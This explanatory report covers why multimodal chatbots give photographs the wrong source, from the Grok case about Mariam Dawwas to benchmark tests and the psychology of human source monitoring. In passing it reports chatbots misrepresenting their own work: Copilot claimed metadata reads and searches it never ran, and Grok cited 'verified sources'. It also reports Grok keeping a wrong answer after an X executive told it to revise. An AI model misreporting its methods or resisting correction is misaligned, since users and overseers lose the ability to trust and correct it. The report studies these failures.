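# Why multimodal models misattribute the provenance of visually similar images

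## What does it mean to mistake where an image came from?

Vision-language models are AI systems that take images and text as input and answer in text. Many people now use them to find out who took a photograph, where and when. Sometimes the model gives the source of a different picture that looks similar. This is a provenance misattribution, which means giving an image a source that belongs to another image or event, or to none.

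On 2 August 2025, Omar al-Qattaa, a photographer for Agence France-Presse, took a picture of Mariam Dawwas, a malnourished nine-year-old, in her mother's arms in Gaza City. Users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, where the picture came from. Grok answered that it showed Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old Yemeni child, in October 2018, as Orsini and Mahieddine reported in *Grok, is that Gaza?* (2025). The answer spread widely, and people accused Aymeric Caron, a French lawmaker who had posted the photograph, of peddling disinformation. When users challenged Grok, it replied: "I do not spread fake news; I base my answers on verified sources." It eventually acknowledged the error, but when users asked again the next day, it said the photograph was from Yemen.

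Tyler Hicks took a famous photograph of Amal Hussain for the New York Times at a hospital in Aslam, northwest of Yemen's capital. Euronews (2018) described it as the human face of the country's humanitarian crisis. The New Arab's *Emaciated girl who symbolised Yemen's famine dies aged seven* (2018) describes her lying on a hospital bed with her ribcage jutting out. Dawwas is in her mother's arms in Gaza City's Rimal neighbourhood, according to the agency caption at Getty Images (2025). Both pictures show an emaciated girl in a wartime hunger crisis, but they differ in setting and composition, and neither is a copy or crop of the other.

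### What Grok could have known

A model's parametric memory is what it can recall from its trained weights, the numbers that training adjusts, without being given the information in the conversation. Oracle's documentation page *xAI Grok 4 (Deprecated)* gives November 2024 as the cutoff for Grok 4's training data, about nine months before al-Qattaa took the Dawwas photograph. AFP's report does not identify the version of Grok that answered, but the photograph was only days old, so no version in service that week could have had correct information about it in parametric memory. Grok may well have had such information about Hussain, whose portrait had been in circulation for almost seven years.

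A correct answer would have had to come from the context, which is everything supplied to the model for the current answer: the question, the images and any documents retrieved by a search. According to xAI's developer documentation, Grok has no knowledge of events beyond its training data unless search tools are on. It is unclear from AFP's report whether Grok searched before it answered. Grok's appeal to "verified sources" is not reliable evidence that it did, because chatbots' accounts of their own methods are unreliable. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* describes one that listed several searches it had never run.

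The difference between memory and context also suggests a plausible reason for the relapse. A user's correction enters the context of one conversation but doesn't change the model's weights, so a new conversation can start from the old error. Louis de Diesbach, a researcher in technological ethics, told AFP much the same about a corrected chatbot: "Its training data has not changed and neither has its alignment." A newer model may have better training data. xAI gives Grok 4.7 a cut-off of May 2026, late enough for its data to include the Dawwas photograph and the press coverage of the mistake. But that data can't include a photograph taken tomorrow, so Grok 4.7 would have the same limitation with it that Grok had with the Dawwas photograph that August.

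### From picture to answer

A common design for a vision-language model has three parts (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026, *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*). An image encoder turns the picture into embeddings, which are lists of numbers arranged so that similar items lie close together. A small network called a projector converts these lists into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted image pieces "exactly as if they were token embeddings" (a token is a word or part of a word), along with the question. The parts can differ enormously in size. Lee and colleagues used an encoder with 400 million parameters, a projector with 50 million and a language model with 743 billion.

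The encoder divides a picture into patches. In Google's Gemma 3, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), a picture of 896 by 896 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 patches, each 14 pixels wide, and the encoder produces one embedding for each of the 4,096 patches. The system then averages neighbouring embeddings to reduce them to 256. Each of these covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels but also carries information from elsewhere in the picture, because the encoder combines information across patches. The language model receives these 256 embeddings, not the pixels. The averaging may remove a small agency credit in a corner.

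Training on pairs of images and captions gives these numbers their use. Vo (2026), in the textbook *From Pixels to Prompts*, gives the standard objective for a model that writes captions. If v stands for the image embeddings and t₁, t₂, … tₙ for the tokens of the caption, training reduces the quantity

L = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, v),

which is large when the model gives low probability to the token that actually comes next. *LatentLens* (2026) describes the same procedure for turning a text-only language model into one that accepts images. After many such pairs, a certain kind of picture raises the probability of certain words.

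This objective doesn't require the model to store a separate record of each picture's photographer, place and date. Training can link a picture strongly to a name, particularly if the pair recurs often, but the link is probabilistic and other pictures can trigger it. Captions also vary in the information they include. Vo describes Conceptual Captions, a collection of about 3.3 million image-caption pairs from the web, whose makers replaced specific names with more general terms to remove personal information. A model whose only captions were of this kind would connect Hicks's photograph with a sick girl in a hospital, but not with a name. It could still learn a good deal about Amal Hussain from news articles, because the language model is also trained on text.

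Lee and colleagues tested their largest system on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images, with and without the images. It answered 56.8% of the questions correctly with the images and 42.3% without them; random guessing would yield 12.2%. The questions are exam-style and unrelated to provenance, and some of the score without images must come from clues in the answer choices. Still, the result shows that a model can answer a question about a picture fluently, and even correctly, from its weights and the wording of the question, without using the picture.

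### Similar pictures, unrelated events

Visual similarity, for a model, is closeness of embeddings. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of their lengths. The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Comparing whole pictures requires a single list for each, such as the average over all patches.

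Suppose an embedding had only three entries, for signs of starvation, an adult holding a child, and a hospital bed. A picture of a starving girl in her mother's arms might get (0.9, 0.4, 0.1), and one of a starving girl on a hospital bed in another country might get (0.9, 0.1, 0.4). Their cosine is about 0.91. A picture of a healthy child in its mother's arms, taken on the first girl's street the same afternoon, might get (0.1, 0.9, 0.1). Its cosine with the first picture is only about 0.51. The two pictures from the same street are further apart than the two from different countries because none of the entries records location. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, few of which have such clear meanings. The cosine for the actual photographs of Dawwas and Hussain would depend on the encoder, and AFP did not measure it.

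The way many encoders learn makes results of this kind likely. In the contrastive training that Vo describes, the system takes a batch of N images with their N captions and computes the cosine of every image with every caption. Call the cosine of image i with caption j, divided by a scaling constant, Sᵢⱼ. For each image, training then reduces

−log( exp(Sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Sᵢⱼ) ),

which pulls the image towards its own caption and pushes it away from the others in the batch. A second term does the same for each caption. If the other captions concern dogs, kitchens and football matches, the encoder can pick out the right one by recognising a malnourished child. It gains little from telling one famine from another, unless a batch happens to contain both. Even then it needs something visible to work with, such as a uniform or a shop sign. The date of a photograph and the name of its maker often leave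 no mark in the pixels at all.

A look-alike is an image that resembles another but has a different source. Closeness in an embedding is good evidence that two images show the same kind of thing, but weak evidence that they show the same event. The Dawwas case alone is not enough to show whether that closeness leads a model to the wrong source.

### What counts as the source

An image's provenance has several fields, and an answer can be right about one and wrong about another. The two photographs have the following values for these fields.

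| Field | Photograph of Dawwas | Photograph of Hussain |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Omar al-Qattaa | Tyler Hicks |
| Place | Rimal, Gaza City | Hospital in Aslam, Yemen |
| Date | 2 August 2025 | October 2018 |
| First publication | AFP | New York Times |
| Photographed or generated | Photographed | Photographed |

Grok's answer took its place and date from the right-hand column and also named the wrong child. Who appears in a picture is strictly a matter of content, but getting it wrong easily leads to errors about provenance. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested seven chatbots and published the results in Columbia Journalism Review. One test image was a photograph of Pope Leo XIV at the Vatican in May 2025. Most of the chatbots got the place right but mistook Leo for one of his predecessors, usually Francis, which led them to the wrong date and photographer. The Tow Center counted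 an answer as correct only if the location, date and photographer were all right, so some of the same answers would pass under a looser standard.

### Five different errors

Grok's answer about Dawwas looks like the source of a similar image. It named a real child and gave the place and month of a real photograph of her, but the picture showed someone else. DW's *Fact check* (2025) found that Grok also misplaced two other photographs from Gaza in the same weeks, locating them in Iraq and Yemen. This report focuses on errors of this kind. Four other kinds of error can produce equally wrong answers, but they have different causes.

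A model may invent a source. The Tow Center gave Microsoft's Copilot a photograph from an earthquake in Myanmar. Copilot attributed it to a "John Smith", at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow, on 23 June 2025. It claimed to have read the file's metadata, which the uploaded screenshot did not contain, and to have consulted three reverse image search engines, which find pages showing a given picture. This is confabulation, a confident but unsupported account of a source that is not a deliberate lie. It can happen even when the model has not confused the image with a similar one.

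A model can mistake where an image came from by drawing the wrong inference from evidence in the picture. Alberto Saiz photographed the floods in Valencia, Spain, for the Associated Press in October 2024, and one person in the picture wore a shirt with the words "Venice Beach". Grok's research mode identified the Spanish-looking number plate and the southern European buildings, but it gave the shirt too much weight and placed the floods in Venice, Italy.

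A model may also say that a real photograph is AI-generated. OpenAI's GPT-5 did this with a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza because, it said, a "thorough reverse search" had not found the image in reputable outlets. In this kind of mistake, the model wrongly says that no camera took the image, rather than attributing it to another picture's source.

Finally, a model can repeat a false caption that it finds online. *Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) describes a search by Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, for a still from a video that appears to show a beach in Goa, India. Social media posts had presented the video as showing asylum seekers arriving in England, and Google's AI summary described people "gathered on Dover Beach". Google told Full Fact that the error came from the search results, which included posts that paired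 the right image with a false description. If so, the search matched the image correctly and the summary repeated the false description. In August 2026, Full Fact (2026) reported that multiple models still gave misinformation about fake content and false claims, even when it had already published articles about them.

These errors are distinct in theory, but the answer alone often does not show which one occurred. "Yemen, October 2018" could come from a memory of Hicks's photograph, or from a post on X whose author had already made the comparison, in which case Grok repeated a false caption. Or the model may have recognised a famine, guessed the country most often linked with famine in its training data, and then added a name that fit. The name is evidence against pure invention, because the child, the country and the month actually belong together.

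A second chatbot making the same error is only limited evidence of the cause. AFP showed the Dawwas photograph to Le Chat, from the French company Mistral AI, and it also answered Yemen, although its training data includes AFP's own articles. The two systems were built separately, but they may have learned from the same famous pictures. They may equally have found the same posts, because Grok's answer had by then spread across the web. A log of what each system retrieved before it replied would show whether a false caption was in the context. If the log showed no false caption, someone would still have to change the picture and ask again to distinguish a guess from a memorized photograph.

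## How often do chatbots name the wrong source?

To measure how often chatbots name the wrong source, researchers need a fixed set of pictures and a record of every answer. News reports can't show the rate, because reporters write about a chatbot's failures and seldom about its successes. The Tow Center's August 2025 test met both requirements and is the most direct measurement of provenance errors so far, although it was not designed to measure confusion between similar pictures.

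### The Tow Center test

The Tow Center chose ten pictures of news events that often attract misinformation, all taken by photojournalists from prominent agencies. The press had published the pictures widely, so a fact-checker could have traced each one fairly quickly with a reverse image search. The researchers asked seven chatbots whether each picture was real and what its location, date and source were. The chatbots were two versions of ChatGPT (o4-mini-high and GPT-5), Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude and Copilot.

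Columbia Journalism Review reported that only 14 of 280 chatbot answers (5%) correctly identified the location, date and photographer. GPT-5 did best, getting all three right in just over a quarter of its answers. If each of the seven chatbots answered 40 queries, GPT-5 gave about 11 of the 14 fully correct answers, and the other six together gave about three in 240 attempts.

The 5% is a rough figure. If the 280 answers were independent, the usual 95% confidence interval would be about 3% to 8%. But they all concern the same ten photographs, so the uncertainty is larger, and ten other photographs could have given quite a different result.

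Location was the easiest of the three fields to get right, followed by the date and then the photographer. That order makes sense, since a picture can show street signs and buildings but usually doesn't show who took it. Chatbots that got the location wrong often went on to get the date and the photographer wrong too. The other 95% were not all misattributions, because partly right answers and refusals also failed the test. The share that named the source of a similar picture is unknown.

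Some chatbots mistook Pope Leo XIV for Francis or Benedict XVI. The Tow Center suggested that this may have happened because there were fewer public photographs of Leo than of earlier popes. If so, the chatbots chose the most likely name for a pope at the Vatican, which doesn't require a memory of any particular photograph of Francis. One ChatGPT model also identified a photograph of an earthquake-damaged kitchen in Morocco as one from wartime Ukraine.

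Every chatbot called at least one of the real photographs AI-generated, and o4-mini-high did this with six of the ten. Sometimes a chatbot called a downloaded copy AI-generated and a screenshot of the same picture real, or the reverse. Modes that spend longer on research produced more answers, but not necessarily more correct ones.

All the models in this test are now out of date. The 5% is for the chatbots of summer 2025, and GPT-5's lead over the others suggests that the figure was already changing.

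### Full Fact's 39 errors

Full Fact's trial used somewhat newer models and fresh claims. From February 2026, its reporters wrote neutral questions that a reader might ask about claims they were checking. Shortly before publishing each fact check, they put the question to several models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4). They asked again after publication to see whether the models would use the fact check. In the first five months, Full Fact identified 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after.

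Six of the 33 cases concern claims in words, such as a remark that Grok wrongly attributed to the mayor of New York. In 16 others, a model accepted a fake, altered or fictional picture or video as real, such as an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair cabin window or a clip from a video game. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro called real footage of a market fire in the United Arab Emirates AI-generated. In the remaining ten, a model attached a picture or video to the wrong event.

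One of the ten is a video of a fire near Glasgow Central Station in March 2026. Grok identified it as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT linked it to footage from the Israeli outlet N12 of a residential fire on Corkidi Street in Tel Aviv on 26 October 2024. Another is a video of a "Unite the Kingdom" march in September 2025, which all three Gemini models and ChatGPT misidentified as the march of the same name in May 2026. The ten also include a picture of a traffic jam in Armenia. Grok described it as people trying to leave Crimea because of fuel shortages, and Gemini 2.5 Pro placed it at the Burning Man festival in Nevada in September 2023.

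Many of these errors have a simpler explanation than confusion between similar scenes. Full Fact was asking about false claims already in circulation, so a model could name the wrong event just by agreeing with the claim. For instance, the Glasgow video was on X with a caption about "firefighting efforts" in Tel Aviv when a user asked Grok about it, according to Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026).

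Cases where two models gave different wrong answers are more informative, because the claim can't easily account for both. Burning Man is a good candidate for a look-alike error. The 2023 festival ended with a much-photographed queue of vehicles after rain turned the site to mud, and nothing about Armenia or Crimea would suggest Nevada. But a different wrong answer isn't always a sign of resemblance. Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook a video of a Gujarati community event in Blackburn for the viral Handforth Parish Council meeting of December 2020, which took place on Zoom and would have looked nothing like the event. Grok said the same video showed a UK city council meeting, so the claim probably included the words "council meeting", which could have led Gemini to Handforth regardless of the picture.

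OpenAI told Full Fact that the prompts contained links to social media posts, not the image or video files, and that this mattered for interpreting the results. This is a fair objection. A model that can't open the video behind a link has only the question and perhaps the text of the post to go on, so its mistake is weak evidence of how it interprets pictures. ChatGPT described one AI-generated image of a political rally in Wigan as "the East Lancs car boot sale", which suggests it may not have seen the image.

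OpenAI also said that Full Fact had not tested the ordinary ChatGPT because it had used an API, which lets software communicate with the model. Google made a similar complaint and added that the Gemini models tested were out of date. Google said it had tried the same claims on the Gemini website and "they were consistently debunked". But it ran this check after Full Fact had contacted it, when a model with search could already find Full Fact's articles, so the result is weaker evidence than it sounds. In the trial itself, every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture was right once the fact check was online. X did not reply.

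Google's point about age has more merit. Gemini 3.1 Pro appears in seven of the 33 entries, compared with ten for 2.5 Pro and 11 for 2.5 Flash. It still made serious mistakes, and it repeated its wrong answers about the market fire and the September march after Full Fact had published the correct ones. Google has since released Gemini 4, so even the newest Gemini in the trial is now a generation behind.

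### Why 39 errors is not an error rate

Full Fact gives the errors but not the number of questions, so its data doesn't provide an error rate. Each of its 39 entries concerns one claim and may cover several models, so one entry can contain several wrong answers. The 33 entries from before publication contain 60 wrong answers.

If the reporters put 100 claims to each of the five models, they would have received 500 answers, and 60 errors would be a rate of 12%. If they used 300 claims, the rate would be 4%. The list is equally compatible with both rates. Either rate would also apply only to claims that a fact-checker had found doubtful enough to investigate, which are surely harder than the average question about a picture.

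Comparisons between models are safer, provided each model received the same questions. Grok appears in 23 of the 33 entries and ChatGPT in nine, a large difference that would remain whatever the total.

Full Fact has since started a benchmark that avoids the problem. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, it put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and scored the answers against a written standard. The questions cover topics such as voter identification and asylum support, and none of the scores concerns the source of an image.

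### The other photographs from Gaza

Individual fact checks can't give an error rate because they don't count total queries, but they record what the chatbot said and who took the picture. Two from the summer of 2025 closely resemble the Dawwas case.

On 26 July 2025, Abdel Kareem Hana of the Associated Press photographed a girl pleading for food in a crowd at a community kitchen in Gaza City. Grok's reply to a user on X misidentified the picture as one of a girl from Iraq's Yazidi minority on a truck near Sinjar mountain, fleeing the Islamic State group on 10 August 2014. DW traced the photograph to the AP with a reverse image search and found that it was one of 11 from the same scene. Another AP picture shows the same girl from a different angle.

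Grok's details varied. *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo*, a fact check for the Australian Associated Press (Dirga, 2025), describes another reply in which Grok gave the date as 11 August and credited Rodi Said, a Reuters photographer. On 28 July Grok corrected itself and named Hana, but the next day it again said that the girl was a Yazidi in Iraq.

Dirga also looked for the photograph Grok had described. Said took pictures of Yazidi refugees in 2014, and one shows a girl of similar age with similar features, but none matches Hana's. Dirga saw a vague resemblance in a picture by another Reuters photographer, Youssef Boudlal, whose caption mentions "a girl from the minority Yazidi sect, fleeing the violence". Grok's description is close to that caption, but Grok credited Said. If the answer drew on real photographs, Grok seems to have combined at least two.

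The other picture shows Yazan Abu Ful, a malnourished two-year-old, with his mother. US senator Bernie Sanders had posted it with a second photograph, and Grok told a user that both showed children in a hospital in Hodeida, Yemen, in 2016. *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot* (Atkinson, 2025) reports that Jehad Alshrafi took the photographs for the AP in Gaza City's Shati refugee camp on 23 July 2025. Yazan was at home, according to the AP's caption. Grok named no child or photographer this time, so there is less reason to think it had memorized a particular picture from Yemen, and it may have guessed a likely famine instead.

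Fact-checkers can also disagree about who took a photograph. The Belgian broadcaster VRT credited a photograph of Yazan from the same day to Omar al-Qattaa of AFP, as Eurovision News Spotlight's *Fact-Check Dispatch* noted. Both agencies may well have photographed him. Identifying the photographer is hard even for people with access to the agencies' archives.

Adam Berry, a professor of data science at the University of Technology Sydney, gave AAP a different explanation for Grok's mistakes. Grok's published instructions told it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. This could help explain why Grok rejected a correct caption, but not why it named Sinjar or Hodeida.

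### Similar errors in the Iran war

On 28 February 2026 a strike hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Within about a day, Grok attributed one video of the aftermath to three different events, according to *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* (Chandra, 2026), a report for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM. Grok first attributed the video to the 2014 Taliban attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan, then to a 2021 attack on a girls' school in Kabul, and finally, correctly, to the Minab strike. When users asked for proof of the Peshawar claim, it linked to an NBC News report and described the footage there as identical to the video, though the two looked nothing alike.

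Grok later attributed its mistake to "similarities with footage from Kabul 2021". This matches the look-alike explanation, but chatbots' accounts of their own workings are unreliable. RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* reports that some users on X were already saying that the strike had never happened and that the footage was propaganda. Grok may instead have picked up the Kabul story from posts like these. Grok also wrongly identified Jakarta, Indonesia, as the location of images of fresh graves for the victims, according to ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it* (2026).

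RTÉ reported an error that is harder to attribute to a false caption. A video showed flames rising from drainage canals along a Tehran boulevard after Israeli strikes. Grok identified it as footage of the Skirball Fire, a 2017 wildfire beside a Los Angeles freeway. Users posted footage of that fire for comparison, and X's head of product told Grok to revise its answer, but it did not change the location. Both scenes show a line of flames beside a road with cars on it, and Grok cited those features as evidence of a match. It attributed the Persian road signs to editing.

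The same article reports another mistake, which had a different cause. Grok identified a real video from Tehran as footage from Italy because it "clearly shows Italian tricolor flags", but Iran's flag has the same three colours.

Grok's answers also changed with the wording of the question. ASL19 found that when users asked about one AI-generated missile video in English, Grok called it real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel, but when they asked in Arabic, it linked the video to Gaza. In June 2025 Grok had placed an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport variously in Beirut, Gaza and Tehran, according to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025). It is therefore hard to say whether a model gets even a single picture wrong. A proper test would ask about each picture many times, in several wordings, and report the share of wrong answers.

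### Models from the second half of 2026

No one appears to have repeated the Tow Center's test on current models. The closest substitutes are geolocation tests, in which models only have to identify where a photograph was taken.

*Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* (Postma and Ramalho, 2026) reports the largest of these tests, run for the investigative group Bellingcat. The test gave a range of models 52 photographs that had never appeared on the internet and asked for one set of coordinates per photograph. Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. The top models placed more than half the photographs within 25 kilometres of the true location, and several models placed at least ten within one kilometre.

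These results are impressive for pictures that no model could have seen before, but good models were still off by more than 25 kilometres on a large share of the photographs. They also rarely declined to answer. Mistral's model refused once in 52 attempts, for lack of information in the image. However, the instructions asked for coordinates, which gave the models little reason to decline.

A smaller test in November found even greater accuracy from one chatbot. 澎湃新闻's *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026), from the Shanghai news outlet known in English as The Paper, used ten photographs from colleagues' phones, taken in ten countries. The median error was 0.39 kilometres for the free version of ChatGPT, running on GPT-6, and 259 kilometres for the free version of Gemini, still on Gemini 3. Gemini mistook a street beside the Hall of Justice in Los Angeles for one in Japan, although the fact-checkers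 had rated that picture the easiest of the ten. Each model had one attempt per picture, so the ranking could easily change on a second run.

Models have clearly become much better at working out a location from visible clues. Location was already the easiest field in 2025, so this is weaker evidence of progress on dates and photographers. A private snapshot also has no published source for a model to find or confuse with another, so a model could do well on all 62 photographs and still give a new news picture the date and photographer of a famous one.

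In the best-known provenance error of late 2026, Grok called an altered photograph real. Kevin Dietsch took the original for Getty Images at a White House state dinner on 24 September, photographing President Trump, China's leader Xi Jinping and their guests. In the altered version, which went viral, Elon Musk seemed to balance cutlery on his finger. Grok repeated its answer when Novak (2026), in *If You Ask Grok, Elon Musk Acted Like a Jackass*, asked again for the technology site Gizmodo. ChatGPT and Gemini recognised the image as fake, and Copilot said there wasn't enough evidence to decide.

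Grok correctly identified the occasion, place and date, but mistook the altered picture for the original photograph. Footage of Musk doing the same trick at an earlier dinner had circulated in 2025, but nothing in Grok's answers suggests that it confused the two events. One picture and four chatbots are too few to establish an error rate. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, had earlier tested chatbots on videos from OpenAI's generator Sora. Grok failed to identify 95% of them as AI-generated and ChatGPT about 92%, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*. These rates measure how often chatbots fail to detect AI-generated videos, rather than how often they name the wrong source, and the models tested have since been replaced.

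### How many cases fit the look-alike pattern?

Further cases show different kinds of error. After the attack at Bondi Beach in Sydney in December 2025, Grok misidentified footage of one scene as Tropical Cyclone Alfred (TNX Africa, *Australia shooting Grok AI misidentifies hero labels survivors injuries as fake*). It also called a genuine photograph of a survivor "staged" or "fake" (The Standard, *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting*). In October 2025, Grok dated new aerial footage from the American channel MSNBC to 2017, relying on a user's proposed correction that X had not approved (That's Nonsense, *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on "fact Checking AI"*). Google's AI summary called an AI-generated picture of a train attack a "still from a BBC news report" (Full Fact, *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon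 train*, 2025). Grok also misidentified a Metropolitan Police video of the 2025 "Unite the Kingdom" rally as footage of an anti-lockdown protest in 2020.

The table sorts 30 cases by their most likely kind. It leaves out the geolocation tests and the fakes that a model accepted as real without giving them a false source.

| Kind of error | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Source of a similar picture or event | Mariam Dawwas; the girl at the Gaza kitchen; Yazan Abu Ful; Pope Leo; the Moroccan kitchen; the Minab school; the Minab graves; the Tehran canal fires; the Armenian traffic jam; the police video of the 2025 rally; the Bondi scene | 11 |
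| Invented source | The Myanmar earthquake; the "BBC" picture of the train attack | 2 |
| Wrong inference from a visible clue | The Valencia floods; the flags in Tehran | 2 |
| Real picture called fake | The Reuters photograph from Gaza; the market fire; a photograph of the Glasgow fire; the Bondi survivor | 4 |
| False caption or claim repeated | Nine of Full Fact's ten wrong events, including the Glasgow video and the September march; the Goa beach; the MSNBC footage | 11 |

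Eleven of the 30 cases fit the look-alike pattern, but several could be classified differently. The September and May marches look as alike as any pair here, and the September case is in the bottom row only because the claim probably supplied the wrong date. The Minab school belongs in that row too if posts on X gave Grok the Kabul story. The 11 in 30 figure is also not an estimate of how often look-alikes cause errors in general. Fact-checkers chose these cases because they were striking or had spread widely, and most involve Grok, whose mistakes are easy to see because it answers in public.

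The evidence that the images resemble each other is weaker than the count suggests. Anyone has put forward a particular picture or clip for comparison in only five of the 11 cases: Dawwas, the girl at the kitchen, the Moroccan kitchen, the Minab school and the Tehran fires. Dirga found only a vague likeness between the Gaza girl and the Yazidi girl, and the NBC footage from Peshawar did not resemble the Minab video at all. The wrong answers match the right ones more reliably in the type of event, such as a famine, an attack on a school or a fire beside a road.

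## Do models confuse similar sources as people do?

People also attach real information to the wrong source. Someone may tell a joke to the friend they first heard it from, or remember a news photograph and place it in the wrong war. Psychologists call working out where information came from "source monitoring", and they have developed ways to distinguish errors that outwardly look the same. In 2026, two research groups adapted these ideas to test whether vision-language models can keep two inputs apart when both are in the context. This ability is related to provenance attribution, but neither group measured provenance misattribution itself.

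### How people infer a source

*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) set out the framework that psychologists still use. Its central idea is that people have to infer where a memory came from, because memories carry no label giving their source. *Monitoring what is real*, a later study, lists the kinds of detail that can help: the place and time of the event, sensory qualities such as colour or pitch, meaning and emotion, and traces of the person's own reasoning. If someone remembers a voice but no pictures from a news story, they probably heard it on the radio. That inference is usually right, but it fails if they were listening to a television in the next room.

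The questions range from trivial to serious. The encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring* describes someone wondering whether they took their medication or only thought about it, and a witness deciding whether they saw a defendant with a knife or heard about the knife later. Psychologists use the term "reality monitoring" for the special case of telling perceived events from imagined ones.

People also rely on general knowledge. According to *Source memory for advertisements*, someone may decide that they read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the newspaper's politics, even if they have no memory of reading it anywhere. The answer will often be right, since newspapers tend to print what suits their politics, but it will be wrong when a newspaper prints something that doesn't. Grok's answer of Yemen may have been a guess of this kind.

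### Similar sources and familiar faces

In *Developmental changes in memory source monitoring*, Lindsay, Johnson and Kwon (1991) varied how similar two sources were and found that people confused memories from similar sources more often than memories from dissimilar ones. They also found that children may be especially vulnerable to this confusion. Thierry, Spence and Memon describe one comparison in which four-year-olds made more mistakes than older children and adults about which of two similar women had said something. When the speakers were a man and a woman, the four-year-olds did as well as the other groups.

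Two women who sound alike are similar sources. The photographs of Dawwas and Hussain are similar items, but their sources, an AFP photographer in Gaza and a New York Times photographer in Yemen, are not especially alike. *Source Memory for Mental Imagery* explains that similar items make it harder for people to tell whether they have encountered a particular item before, while similar sources make it harder to tell where they encountered it.

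*Reality monitoring of physically similar and conceptually related objects* (Henkel and Franklin, 1998) is closer to the Dawwas case because it used similar items. Participants saw some objects and imagined others. They were more likely to claim that they had seen an imagined object if it looked like something they had seen, and the error rate rose with the number of look-alikes they had seen. A critique, *Measuring memory for source*, called the experiments well designed but questioned an assumption behind their measure of source memory.

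Henkel and Franklin also found the error when the imagined object was related in meaning to one that participants had seen. Two pictures of famine are related in both appearance and meaning, so even if a model behaved like these participants, its errors wouldn't show that visual resemblance was responsible. The cases that fact-checkers collected have the same ambiguity.

A familiar face can also mislead people. *The more "mental miles" traveled during daydreaming task, the greater one's susceptibility* describes a railway ticket agent who was robbed at work and later picked a sailor out of a police line-up. The sailor could prove he had been elsewhere. He looked familiar because the agent had sold him tickets several times before. Psychologists call this kind of error unconscious transference. *Blame Conformity* applies the term to witnesses who mistake an innocent bystander for the perpetrator.

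Cash, Papesh and Harrison produced a version of this error in the laboratory in *False Memories of Familiar Faces* (2025). They used the faces of American celebrities, whom nearly all students could name, and of European actors, whom hardly any could. In their second experiment, 100 students saw these faces against backgrounds such as a beach or a jail. Some faces appeared once, some three times with the same background, and some three times with a different background each time. The students then saw other photographs of the same people, each against a background, and had to say whether the person had appeared with that background before.

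When students had seen a face with three different backgrounds and were tested on it with a fourth, they wrongly accepted the pairing 28% of the time for celebrities and 16% for unfamiliar actors. For faces they had seen only once, the rates were 15% and 8%. When they had seen a face three times with the same background, the error rates for celebrities and unfamiliar actors did not reliably differ. Errors were therefore most common for well-known faces that were not firmly linked to one background.

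Despite these figures, the students remembered the celebrities' locations better than those of the unfamiliar actors. They accepted correct pairings far more often for celebrities, for example 63% against 34% among the faces with three backgrounds. They also scored 1.57 for celebrities and 0.82 for unfamiliar actors on d′, the standard measure of how well someone separates true pairings from false ones. But familiarity also made them readier to say yes. Cash and colleagues suggest that a strong feeling of familiarity overrides the more laborious judgement about whether the face and the place belong together.

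The students saw the same person twice, whereas Grok confused two different children, so the parallel is only partial. The confusion between the two "Unite the Kingdom" marches in Full Fact's list is a closer parallel.

### Recognising an item without knowing its source

People can often recognise something without knowing where they met it. Tanyas, Liss and Kuhlmann (2024) explain in *Information accumulation on the item versus source test of source monitoring* that recognition can succeed on rather undifferentiated information, while naming a source requires more complete information. A test score reflects both abilities, as well as guessing. Riefer, Hu and Batchelder argued in *Response Strategies in Source Monitoring* that several guessing habits can interact to make such data misleading, and showed the problem in two published findings.

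Batchelder and Riefer (1990), in *Multinomial Processing Models of Source Monitoring*, offered a way to separate these factors. In a typical experiment, people learn some items from source A and others from source B. They then see all of these mixed with new items and answer "A", "B" or "new" for each. The probability that someone answers "A" to an item that really came from A is

P("A" | A) = Dd + D(1 − d)a + (1 − D)bg

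Each letter is a probability between 0 and 1:

- D is the probability that the person recognises the item as one they have met before.
- d is the probability that, having recognised it, they also remember its source.
- a is the probability that they guess "A" for an item they recognise but whose source they don't remember.
- b is the probability that they guess they have met an item they don't recognise.
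- g is the probability that they then guess "A" for it.

Suppose D = 0.8, d = 0.5, a = 0.5, b = 0.2 and g = 0.5. For 100 items from source A, the person would answer as follows.

| What happens | Probability | Answers "A" | Answers "B" | Answers "new" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the item and remembers its source | Dd | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Recognises the item and guesses its source | D(1 − d) | 20 | 20 | 0 |
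| Doesn't recognise the item, but guesses it is old and guesses a source | (1 − D)b | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Doesn't recognise the item and calls it new | (1 − D)(1 − b) | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Total | 1 | 62 | 22 | 16 |

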